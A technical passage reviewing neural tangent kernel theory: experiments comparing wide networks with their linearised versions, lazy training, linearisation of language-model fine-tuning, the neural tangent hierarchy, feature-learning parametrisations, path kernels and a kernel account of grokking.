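One experiment tested the path the function takes during training, using 512 MNIST digits and a target equal to the initial function plus half of the second kernel principal component. With a fixed kernel, the error would stay proportional to that component, so the function would move to its target in a straight line. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all strayed from the line, but the wider ones strayed less, and their progress along it was closer to the predicted curve.

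The narrower networks converged faster, which surprised Jacot and colleagues. They suggested the kernel's inflation as the reason, since multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant. They also warned against concluding that narrow networks train faster in general, because the stable kernel of a wide network should tolerate larger learning rates.

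A year later, Lee and colleagues measured how the changes depend on the width $n$. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. Relative to initial size, the change in the weights between hidden layers fell like $1/n$, while the change in the first and last layers fell only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The rates differ because the layers have different numbers of weights. The total movement in each layer stays of order one, but a matrix of $n^2$ standard Gaussian weights has length $n$, whereas the first layer, with a fixed number of weights per neuron, has a length of order $\sqrt{n}$. The relative change in the kernel also fell at close to $1/n$.

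The initial kernel of a finite network differs randomly from the limiting kernel by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Because the kernel's later movement shrinks faster than this as width grows, a wide network's own initial kernel should predict its training more accurately than the limiting kernel does. Lee and colleagues confirmed this with a fully connected network of five hidden layers and 2,048 neurons per layer, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

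### A network and its linearised version side by side

In the same experiment, the linearised network reproduced the paths of individual outputs and weights, as well as the training and test losses. The ensemble of 100 networks of width 8,192 extended the test to whole distributions, using inputs on the line between two training images of different classes.

Lee and colleagues' most demanding test used a wide residual network, a convolutional image network in which each block's input is added to its output. They gave every layer 1,024 channels and trained the network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with squared loss, momentum and batches of eight images. They trained the linearised version with the same method instead of solving its equations. The two networks' losses, accuracies and outputs on individual images agreed closely throughout training.

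The conditions favoured agreement because Lee and colleagues chose learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation, and widths large enough for the size of the dataset. They found that the gap between a network and its linearised version shrinks with width but grows with the number of training examples.

The RKHS norm helps explain the effect of dataset size, since it measures how far a linearised network's parameters move to fit the data. The farther they move, the more the gradients can change direction. An extra training point adds a condition that the function must meet, so it can never reduce the distance. In the earlier two-point example, fitting the first point alone with target 1 requires a squared norm of 1. Adding the second point raises it to 1.36 if its target is 1 and to 3.78 if its target is $-1$.

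The gap also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, Lee and colleagues found that it grew much larger late in training if the two models had already diverged before the logits began to grow steadily.

### Making standard networks lazy

Wide networks can follow their linearised versions closely, but the linearised versions may not explain why neural networks perform well. In 2019, Chizat and colleagues tested this explanation on VGG-11, a common convolutional network for images. They subtracted its initial output, multiplied what remained by a scale factor $\alpha$, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with squared loss. As $\alpha$ rose from 1, the standard setting, to $10^7$, test accuracy dropped significantly and then levelled off. The share of ReLU neurons active on the same inputs before and after training approached 100% for large $\alpha$, a strong sign that the network had become effectively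 linear in its parameters.

Chizat and colleagues then widened the lazy networks to give them a better chance of performing well, using eight times as many channels for VGG-11 and seven times as many for ResNet-18, a residual network. This time they used cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
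| VGG-11, widened | 61.0% | 61.7% | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, widened | 55.0% | 56.7% | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The lazy networks were also well behind two older methods that train a linear classifier on fixed image features and reach 82.3% and 84.2%. So a model can exceed 62% on this dataset without learning its features, but the gradients of a randomly initialised VGG-11 or ResNet-18 are a poor choice of fixed features, at least when gradient descent does the fitting.

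### Slow training or worse generalisation?

The training accuracies of 61.0% and 55.0% weaken the comparison, because a linearised network with far more parameters than images should be able to fit nearly all of its training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor fit to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel's largest eigenvalue is far larger than most of the others. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so errors along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues hardly change. Their first VGG-11 experiment ran for 70 epochs, or about 27,000 steps. In that many steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, the error along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 40,000 times smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$ would only halve.

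The 61.7% is therefore the accuracy of a partly trained linearised network. An exact solution avoids this problem because it inverts the Gram matrix, so the result doesn't depend on how fast each component decays. In 2019, Arora and colleagues introduced an exact computation of the limiting kernel of a convolutional network and reached 77.4% on CIFAR-10 without adding altered copies of the training images. The corresponding finite-width network, trained without extras such as batch normalisation, scored about six percentage points higher.

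That comparison is fairer than the one between 61.7% and 89.7%, and the gap is much smaller. But the architecture was different, so the 16 points between 61.7% and 77.4% do not measure how much accuracy VGG-11 loses to poor conditioning. More data also helps kernels. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) used altered copies of the images to make the CIFAR-10 training set 20 times larger and reached 91.2% with a fixed kernel. This matches the accuracy of the widened ResNet-18 from 2019, though the best trained networks do considerably better.

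Poor conditioning does not explain every gap. Chizat and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a network of three ReLU neurons. With two-dimensional inputs, both a lazy and a non-lazy network brought the training loss close to zero. The non-lazy network's neurons lined up with those three, while the lazy network's neurons barely moved. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training points and 50 neurons, the test loss grew as larger initial weights made training lazier, until it reached that of the linearised model. Lazier training still did worse when training was stopped at the best time. The target depends on only three directions in the input space, and a network that can turn its neurons towards them has an advantage that a fixed kernel cannot gain by training longer.

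### How close tracking and a large gap can both occur

Lee and colleagues compared a network with its linearised version under conditions where theory predicts they will agree. Chizat and colleagues compared a lazy network with one trained in the usual way. They also pointed out that a network that behaves like its linearised version shares its weaknesses, so close agreement is not evidence of good performance. They did not deny that very wide networks are lazy, but argued that networks that perform well are far from that limit.

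Width alone does not determine how closely a network follows the fixed-kernel flow. Even with eight times its usual number of channels, VGG-11 fitted 99.9% of the training data under standard training, while its lazy counterpart reached only 61.0%. The learning rate and the scaling of the weights also matter. A small learning rate avoids the catapult mechanism and the edge of stability, both of which change the kernel. More training examples and longer training also increase the distance from the linearised model, particularly under cross-entropy.

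Architecture affects both the agreement and the size of the gap. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which infinitely wide networks, treated as Gaussian processes, did as well as finite ones or better for many fully connected architectures. The infinitely wide networks did worse for convolutional networks without pooling, the step that averages features across an image. Minoza and colleagues found that attention can be harder still to linearise, even in the simplified form described earlier.

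### Fitting an image and filling in a hole

A study of neural fields illustrates how much the choice of task affects such comparisons. A neural field is a network that represents a single image by mapping the coordinates of each point to its colour. In *Kernel Reboot*, Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues (2026) trained one with five hidden layers of 256 neurons on a photograph of a flower for 1,000 steps. They compared it with the solution for an infinitely wide network trained to convergence, and with the kernel of a finite network applied for the equivalent of 1,000 steps.

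They measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. Each 20-decibel increase means the root mean square error is ten times smaller. The table also gives this error as a share of the full range of pixel values.

| Task and method | Ratio | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image given: trained network | 32.12 dB | 2.5% |
| Whole image given: infinite-width kernel | 101.79 dB | 0.0008% |
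| Whole image given: finite-width kernel | 18.93 dB | 11% |
| Inside a hidden region: trained network | 9.03 dB | 35% |
| Inside a hidden region: infinite-width kernel | 12.07 dB | 25% |

The infinite-width kernel scored almost perfectly because every pixel of the image was a training point, and kernel regression fits its training points by construction. The score therefore doesn't show that this kernel describes real training well. The finite-width kernel did far worse, but its training time was also limited, so comparing the two kernels doesn't isolate the effect of width. Comparing the trained network with the finite-width kernel is more informative, because both were limited to 1,000 steps. The trained network's error was less than a quarter of the finite-width kernel's, as one would expect if the network's kernel adapted to the image during training.

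Mallak and colleagues then hid a circular region in the middle of a photograph and used both methods to fill it in. The infinite-width kernel had the smaller pixel error but produced a blur with rough transitions at the edge. The trained network produced flowers, which look more plausible but increase the pixel error when they are in the wrong place. Neither result was close to the true image. Each result comes from a single photograph, so they are little evidence of average performance, but they show that a method can fit the given pixels almost perfectly and still predict the missing ones poorly.

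### The kernel changes most at the start

A kernel that changes over the whole of training may still be nearly fixed for much of it. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tracked the kernels of several image networks through standard training. The kernels changed rapidly and erratically in the first few epochs, and within three or four epochs they predicted much better than the initial kernels. After that they changed more slowly, at a roughly constant speed. Kernels taken 15% to 45% of the way through training performed as well as the fully trained network.

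The initial kernel describes standard training badly, but the kernel from later in training may describe the rest of it well. Even then, the kernel only partly stabilises, and the useful features come from the early phase, which the fixed-kernel theory leaves out.

Measurements on transformers are more mixed. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points for 800 epochs. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel fell sharply within 50 epochs, and the ten-by-ten matrix looked the same from epoch 219 onwards. This fits the pattern Fort and colleagues described, although ten points show only a small part of a kernel. By contrast, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites evidence that the leading eigenvectors of the kernels of transformers trained on modular arithmetic shift while the networks move from memorising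 to generalising.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network and usually needs only a small change in behaviour, so the parameters may stay close to where they start. The kernel at the pretrained weights also already contains learned features. In 2022, Malladi and colleagues tested the fixed-kernel picture on 14 language tasks. They found that fine-tuning often behaves like training with a fixed kernel if a prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word, much as in pretraining, though this did not hold for every task.

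Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to enforce this behaviour by penalising distance from the pretrained parameters, the same kind of penalty that Plenk and colleagues used to keep logits finite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. The results below are for SST-2, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the network and those of its linearised version.

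| Penalty strength | Distance from pretrained parameters | Divergence | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6% |

A moderate penalty does not reduce accuracy, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that it brings fine-tuning closer to the linearised model. But the divergence fell much less than the distance. The strongest penalty made the distance almost nine times smaller and the divergence only about 40% smaller, and the divergence hardly changed between penalties of 0 and 1. A divergence of 0.54 is also substantial for a choice between two classes. It arises, for instance, when the network assigns a class a probability of 99% and the linearised version assigns it 55%. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence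 was lower, between 0.11 and 0.21. For this model, then, linearisation describes fine-tuning only roughly.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernels of two larger models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, each with about eight billion parameters, while fine-tuning them with LoRA to classify the sentiment of financial texts. The kernels changed during training but kept almost the same direction. With each Gram matrix treated as a vector, the cosine similarity between the current matrix and the initial one stayed above 0.99.

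If the kernel changes only in size, so that $\Theta_t = a(t)\, \Theta_0$, the function follows the same path as with a fixed kernel, but at a different speed. Measuring time by $u = \int_0^t a(s)\, ds$ removes the difference in speed. The one-neuron model with scalar inputs is an example, since its kernel triples in size while the cosine stays at 1. Wang and colleagues prove an approximate version for kernels that also change direction slightly. For a cosine of 0.99, their bound allows an extra term of up to about 14% of the size that the original kernel could produce.

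Even so, a high cosine can hide changes that matter, because the largest eigenvalues dominate it and one of them is often far larger than the rest. Jacot and colleagues found that the first eigenvalue for MNIST was more than 40 times the second. If training completely removed the second and third components, the cosine computed from the three leading eigenvalues would still be above 0.999, yet the kernel could no longer correct any error along those two components. The cosine test therefore shows that the dominant part of the kernel is stable, but it is weak evidence about the directions in which training is slow.

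Wang and colleagues did find the initial kernel useful for choosing training data. They used an approximation of it to pick 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from a specialised field such as medicine or law. Fine-tuning on the combined data improved average performance by 8.7 points for the Llama model and 5.1 for the Qwen model, compared with less than one point for the 1,000 specialised examples alone.

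Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, justify a kernel analysis of LLaMA-3-8B on the grounds that its weights moved little, by less than 0.011 on average in every parameter group. This is weak support on its own, because small changes add up. If eight billion parameters each move by 0.001, the whole weight vector moves a distance of about 89. Kowsher and Chen accordingly treat the kernel as a guide to designing a method, not an exact description of training.

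Their method saves memory by computing gradients through only some of the words, or tokens, in a text. The kernel analysis suggests that the last positions are the most useful, since only they can draw on everything before them. In an idealised case, the last position alone would be enough. On five tests of everyday reasoning, training through 10 positions gave an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 83.1% for the full text. Training through 50 positions matched the full text, and 300 positions gave 83.8%. A small share of the positions was therefore enough, but still far more than the single position needed in the idealised case. Kowsher and Chen attribute this difference to the limited number of training steps, which the idealised analysis ignores.

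Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest contrast in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For several published models, they took the first-order expansion around the starting model, evaluated it at the final parameters, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the fine-tuned model.

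| Starting model | Fine-tuning | Divergence from linearised model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | supervised, mixed data | 12.73 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | supervised, mathematics and code | 17.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.06 |
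| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | reinforcement learning, code | 0.125 |

The fairest comparison is between the two runs that start from Qwen3-8B-Base. Their divergences differ by a factor of more than 400. The kernel showed the same pattern. On 256 examples, reinforcement learning barely changed the kernel entries of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while supervised fine-tuning changed many of them substantially.

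This test is easier to pass than Lee and colleagues' comparison for two reasons. The divergence would also be near zero if fine-tuning had hardly changed a model's predictions, so the small values partly reflect how little reinforcement learning altered these models. The expansion also uses the real model's final parameters, so a small divergence does not show that training the linearised model from the start would have given the same result. The large values for supervised fine-tuning are more conclusive, and show that starting from pretrained weights is not enough to keep a model in the lazy regime.

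Reinforcement learning doesn't stay in the linear regime indefinitely either. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems for 2,048 steps instead of 512, the linear approximation began to break down. Over the same period, the model solved more of the problems that had been out of its reach but became less accurate on easier ones.

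## What happens when the kernel moves?

The function-space equation remains exact when the kernel moves, but it is no longer closed, so one also needs an equation for $\Theta_t$.

### An equation for the kernel

The chain rule gives the kernel's rate of change just as it gave the kernel. The value $\Theta_t(x, x')$ depends on time only through the parameters, and gradient flow moves these at the velocity $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. Therefore

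$$\partial_t \Theta_t(x, x') = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta^{(3)}_t(x, x', x_i)\, c_i, \qquad \Theta^{(3)}_t(x, x', x'') = \nabla_\theta \Theta_t(x, x') \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'').$$

The new object takes three inputs. Writing $H_x$ for the Hessian of the network function at $x$, the product rule turns it into

$$\Theta^{(3)}_t(x, x', x'') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top H_{x'} \nabla_\theta f(x'') + \nabla_\theta f(x')^\top H_x \nabla_\theta f(x'').$$

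The kernel's rate of change is zero for a model that is linear in its parameters, and small when the Hessians of the model's outputs with respect to the parameters are small. It also depends on the loss derivatives $c_i$, so the errors that change the function also change the kernel.

The three-input kernel changes too, at a rate that involves a four-input kernel, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019) named this chain of equations the neural tangent hierarchy in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. Knowing the function and the kernel is not enough to avoid these further equations, because two parameter settings can give the same function and kernel, yet the kernel can then change differently (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*).

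Finite-width theory cuts the hierarchy off at a level where the remaining terms are small. The earlier network of many neurons, $f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i a_i w_i x$, shows where. At its single training point the levels are

$$\Theta^{(3)} = \frac{4f}{n}, \qquad \Theta^{(4)} = \frac{4\,\Theta}{n}, \qquad \Theta^{(5)} = \frac{16 f}{n^2}, \qquad \Theta^{(6)} = \frac{16\,\Theta}{n^2},$$

so every two levels bring another factor of $1/n$. The fixed-kernel theory sets $\Theta^{(3)}$ to zero. The first correction keeps $\Theta^{(3)}$ and $\Theta^{(4)}$ but holds the latter at its initial value. When training moves the prediction from 0 to 3 with 100 neurons, the kernel goes from 2 to 2.0881, and the corrected theory gives 2.0874. With one neuron the kernel ends at 6.32 and the corrected theory gives only 5.55.

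### A wide network whose kernel keeps moving

Now divide the sum by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, and multiply the learning rate by $n$ to compensate:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i w_i x.$$

The training example is still $x = 1$, $y = 3$. The factors of $n$ cancel in the parameter speeds, which become $\dot a_i = (3 - f)\,w_i$ and $\dot w_i = (3 - f)\,a_i$. Counting the learning rate as part of the kernel, its value at the training point is $\Theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i^2 + w_i^2)$ as before, and

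$$\dot f = (3 - f)\,\Theta, \qquad \dot \Theta = 4\,(3 - f)\, f.$$

Eliminating time as before gives

$$\Theta^2 = \Theta_0^2 + 4\,(f^2 - f_0^2).$$

The width no longer appears, so from $\Theta_0 = 2$ and $f_0 = 0$ the kernel ends at $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$ whether the network has one neuron or a billion. A wide network with standard Gaussian starting parameters begins very close to these values. Infinite width therefore makes the kernel predictable but is not enough to keep it constant during training.

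The neurons change just as much. During training, each sum $a_i + w_i$ grows by a factor of 2.48, and each difference $a_i - w_i$ shrinks by the same factor. The correlation between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights rises from zero to 0.95. This is a very simple case of feature learning. Cutting off the hierarchy would fail here because $\Theta^{(3)} = 4f$ and $\Theta^{(4)} = 4\Theta$ at every width.

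### Which scalings let features move

Both versions belong to one family. Divide the sum by $n^{d + 1/2}$ and multiply the learning rate by $n^{2d}$. The same calculation gives

$$\Theta^2 = \Theta_0^2 + 4\, n^{2d - 1} (f^2 - f_0^2),$$

with $d = 0$ for the first network and $d = \frac{1}{2}$ for the second. The table shows the final kernel value, again starting from 2 and moving the prediction from 0 to 3.

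| Exponent $d$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 10{,}000$ | $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.088 | 2.0009 | 2.00001 |
| 1/4 | 2.757 | 2.088 | 2.009 |
| 1/2 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

Any exponent below one half leads to a constant kernel eventually, though it may take a very wide network to get there.

Halverson derives the corresponding conditions for deep networks. Layer $\ell$ multiplies its weights by $n^{-a_\ell}$, the weights start with variance $n^{-b_\ell}$, the output is divided by $n^d$, and the learning rate is proportional to $n^{2d - c}$. Three requirements then restrict the exponents:

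| Requirement as $n$ grows | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values start at a finite size | $2a_1 + b_1 = 0$ | $2a_\ell + b_\ell = 1$ |
| Predictions move at a finite speed | $2a_1 + c = 0$ | $2a_\ell + c = 1$ |
| Hidden values move at a finite speed | $d = \frac{1}{2}$ | $d = \frac{1}{2}$ |

The first layer differs because it sums over the input coordinates, whose number does not grow with the width. When the first two requirements hold, hidden values move at a speed proportional to $n^{d - 1/2}$. In the NTK parametrisation $d = 0$, so this speed goes to zero as the width $n$ grows.

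One exponent remains free, because changes to the explicit factors can be offset by changes to the initial variance and the learning rate. Choosing $a_\ell = \frac{1}{2}$ for the later layers gives standard Gaussian weights, a total factor of $1/n$ at the output and a learning rate proportional to $n$, as in the example above. If the learning rate must not depend on width, then $c = 1$, $a_\ell = 0$ and $a_1 = -\frac{1}{2}$. Halverson presents this version as the maximal update parametrisation, which engineers use to preserve feature learning in larger models without retuning the learning rate.

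Yang and Hu (2020) introduced the maximal update parametrisation in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They classified this family of scalings and proved that, whenever training is stable and changes the network's function, a scaling either learns features in the infinite-width limit or trains with a fixed kernel. The standard parametrisation falls on the kernel side, and they call the lack of feature learning a fatal weakness of the tangent kernel as a model of real networks. Their experiments used few-shot learning and Word2Vec, which is meant to learn useful vectors for words and so cannot be described by a limit in which hidden representations stay random. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that "maximal" means that every layer learns features, and that reducing any layer's exponent $a_\ell$ further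 would make its values or their updates blow up as the width grows.

### Closing the equations without freezing the kernel

For a network with one hidden layer and the $1/n$ scaling, one can follow the distribution of the neurons instead of the hierarchy. This is the mean-field description, which Huang and Deng (2026) review in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. Let $\rho_t(a, w)$ be the density of neurons with output weight $a$ and incoming weights $w$. Then

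$$f_t(x) = \int a\,\sigma(w \cdot x)\, \rho_t(a, w)\, da\, dw, \qquad \partial_t \rho_t = \nabla \cdot \big(\rho_t \nabla \Psi_t\big), \qquad \Psi_t(a, w) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, a\, \sigma(w \cdot x_i).$$

Every neuron moves downhill on the same potential $\Psi_t$, which depends on the other neurons only through the predictions. The density determines the function and the kernel, so the equation is closed. In the example, the density starts as a round Gaussian in the plane of $a$ and $w$. Training stretches it along the line $a = w$ and squeezes it perpendicular to that line, but it stays Gaussian.

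The training of some models can be tracked with only a few numbers. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) study models that are quadratic in their weights, as the example is. Let $u_i$ be the vector of all the weights of neuron $i$. They prove that under stochastic gradient descent, the updates to the sum $\sum_i u_i$ and the matrix $M = \sum_i u_i u_i^\top$ depend only on the current values of these two quantities and the data. In the example, $u_i = (a_i, w_i)$, so $M$ contains the sums of $a_i^2$, $a_i w_i$ and $w_i^2$, which determine both $f$ and $\Theta$.

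They also prove that, near zero weights, the leading approximation to any smooth layer of interchangeable units is a quadratic model, provided a unit's gradient is zero when its own weights are zero. For an attention layer, the quadratic model includes only the value and output weights, and the query and key weights first appear at fourth order. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't smooth, and it guarantees the approximation only while the weights are small.

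Deep networks are harder because random matrices connect their layers. At time $t$, the weights between two hidden layers equal their initial values $W(0)$ plus all the updates so far. The same $W(0)$ multiplies the hidden values at every moment of training, and its transpose multiplies the backpropagated derivatives. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, average over this matrix. For Gaussian weights, the average depends on the neighbouring layers only through quantities such as

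$$\Phi(t, s) = \frac{1}{n}\, \sigma(h(t)) \cdot \sigma(h(s)), \qquad G(t, s) = \frac{1}{n}\, g(t) \cdot g(s),$$

where $h$ lists a layer's values before the nonlinearity and $g$ its backpropagated derivatives, for any pair of inputs. A further term links the forward and backward uses of the same matrix.

In the wide limit these averages over neurons are no longer random. Given the averages, each neuron follows a random path independently of the others in its layer. The averages computed from these paths must equal the averages we started with, and this condition closes the equations. Physicists call this method dynamical mean-field theory. The tangent kernel at time $t$ is then a sum of products of the layers' values of $\Phi(t,t)$ and $G(t,t)$.

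Closing the equations requires tracking the whole history of training. For 100 inputs and 100 time steps, each function such as $\Phi$ has $10^8$ entries per layer, whereas a fixed-kernel theory needs one Gram matrix with $10^4$ entries.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

One can also leave the kernel's motion unsolved and integrate the function-space equation over training:

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \int_0^T \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, c_i(t)\, dt.$$

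Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, built a much-discussed claim on this formula. He defines the path kernel as the tangent kernel integrated over the path of the parameters, $P(x, x_i) = \int_0^T \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, dt$. Multiplying and dividing by it gives

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, P(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{\int_0^T \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, c_i(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, dt}.$$

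This looks like a kernel machine, a model that predicts by adding up kernel values with one coefficient per training point. Domingos concludes that gradient descent produces approximately such a model, whatever the architecture. The approximation comes from the size of the steps, since the formula is exact for gradient flow.

However, $\alpha_i$ depends on the test input $x$, because it is an average of $-c_i$ weighted by the tangent kernel between $x_i$ and $x$. In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are the same for every test input. For example, if $f(x) = a\, w \cdot x$ starts from $a = 1$ and $w = (1, 1)$ and is trained on the input $(1, 0)$ with target 3 until $t = 0.5$, the coefficient of the training point is 0.87 for the test input $(1, 0)$ and 0.93 for $(0, 1)$. The kernel value grows from 2 to 5.46 for the first test input and only from 1 to 1.65 for the second, so the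 first average gives more weight to the later, smaller errors.

*The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), which extends the construction to quantum machine learning, leaves open whether such models form a wider class than kernel machines, but says the two are clearly equivalent for infinitely small learning rates. The calculation above uses infinitely small steps, which make the formula exact, but the coefficients still depend on the test input.

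*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) avoids this problem for finite steps. The loss derivatives $c_i$ stay fixed during a step, so the same coefficients apply to every test input. The kernel for that step compares the training gradient at the step's starting point with the test gradient averaged along the straight line to the next parameters. In the one-neuron model at $a = w = 1$ with target 3 and learning rate 0.1, the tangent kernel at the start predicts that the output rises by 0.40, while the averaged kernel gives the true rise of 0.44. The trained network is exactly a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

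Even so, the kernels depend on the path and hence on the training targets. Any function $g$ that is nonzero at some training point is a kernel machine for the kernel $g(x)\,g(x')$, so calling a model a kernel machine is informative only if something restricts the kernel independently of the function being represented. The NTK limit restricts the kernel in this way, but the path kernel formula does not. The formula is still useful because it divides a prediction exactly into contributions from individual training points.

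### Kernels that align with the target

A kernel that moves during training tends to grow in the directions needed to fit the targets. A small example is the model $f(x) = a_1 w_1 x_1 + a_2 w_2 x_2$, trained on the input $(1, 0)$ with target 3 and the input $(0, 1)$ with target 1. If all four parameters start at 0.01, the Gram matrix stays diagonal, its diagonal entries are twice the predictions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and each prediction obeys $\dot f_k = f_k\,(y_k - f_k)$.

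| Time | Prediction 1 (target 3) | Prediction 2 (target 1) | Gram matrix diagonal | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002, 0.0002 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 6.00, 0.08 | 0.90 |
| End | 3 | 1 | 6, 2 | 0.89 |

The last column uses the alignment ratio from Jiang and colleagues' study of the edge of stability. The kernel is equally large in both directions at first, but by the end it is three times larger in the direction of the larger target.

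The same model learns in sudden steps. The first prediction reaches half its target at $t = 3.4$ and the second at $t = 9.2$. Starting the parameters at 0.0001 instead delays these steps to $t = 6.5$ and $t = 18.4$, doubling the gap between them. Ziyin and colleagues find this pattern in quadratic models whose data matrices have the same eigenvectors. These models learn one direction after another, and smaller initial weights lengthen the time between steps. When many such steps overlap, the loss can follow a smooth power law in training time.

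The kernel grows here because $\dot\Theta$ contains the product of the remaining error and the current prediction. Li and Huang (2026) derive a matrix version in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*. They study the feature kernel $K = \Phi^\top \Phi$, where the columns of $\Phi$ list the last hidden layer's values at each training input. This is the output layer's contribution to the tangent kernel, up to scaling. For a network with $C$ outputs, let $\hat Y$ be the matrix of predictions and $R$ the negative derivative of the loss with respect to them. If the output weights $W$ adapt much faster than the features, and both carry a penalty on their squared size, then

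$$\dot K = R\,\hat Y^\top + \hat Y R^\top - 2\mu K,$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty on the features.

Their main theorem does not need the fast output weights. When the features stop moving, $\mu \Phi = W^\top R^\top$. The right-hand side has rank at most $C$, so the feature kernel does too, however many neurons and training points there are. For squared loss they also find the eigenvalues. If $\lambda$ is the penalty on the output weights and $s$ an eigenvalue of the target matrix $YY^\top$, the matching eigenvalue of the kernel is

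$$\lambda \left( \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda\mu}} - 1 \right)$$

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. With $\lambda = \mu = 1$, target components of strength 9 and 4 get kernel eigenvalues 2 and 1, and the network discards any component weaker than 1.

These theorems assume an idealised model in which the features at each training input can take any values, whereas a real network must produce all its features with shared weights. In Li and Huang's numerical experiments, the results matched the eigenvalue formula, and stronger penalties reduced the rank to about the number of classes. The rank limit does not apply to the full tangent kernel, which also includes the contributions of the lower layers.

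### Addition modulo 97

A network sometimes fits its training data long before it predicts new examples correctly. Researchers call this delay grokking, and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* attributes it to slow growth of the kernel after the network has fitted the training data. The explanation starts with weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero and leaves a small error.

For a bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by its square. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ therefore pulls the predictions towards zero at the rate $2\lambda$. With time rescaled to absorb constants, the residuals under squared loss obey

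$$\dot r = -(G + 2\lambda I)\, r - 2\lambda\, y.$$

If $G$ were constant, the fraction of the target left unlearned along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\Lambda$ would settle at $2\lambda/(\Lambda + 2\lambda)$. The fraction is 10% if $\Lambda = 18\lambda$ and 50% if $\Lambda = 2\lambda$. This result is a theorem that holds for any dataset.

Combining this error with the hierarchy gives equations in which the residuals change the kernel through $\Theta^{(3)}$, while weight decay shrinks it at the rate $2\lambda$. To solve them, the paper considers a single direction of the target. It assumes that this direction remains nearly an eigenvector of $G$, that other directions barely affect it, and that correcting an error along it strengthens the kernel there at a constant, positive rate. For these reduced equations, the paper proves that the kernel settles at a positive strength in directions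 that the target contains and decays to zero in the others. It does not prove that the rate is positive during training. In the many-neuron example, the rate is $4f/n$, which is positive and nearly constant once the prediction is close to a positive target.

The experiment trained a network of 256 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 97, using 2,376 of the 4,753 possible pairs. The kernel matrix was averaged over examples with the same answer and rescaled so that its overall size did not matter. Between updates 3,000 and 20,000 it became increasingly periodic, and its leading eigenvectors turned into waves, which suit modular addition. Training accuracy was flat for much of this period. This was a single run, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how reliably it occurs.

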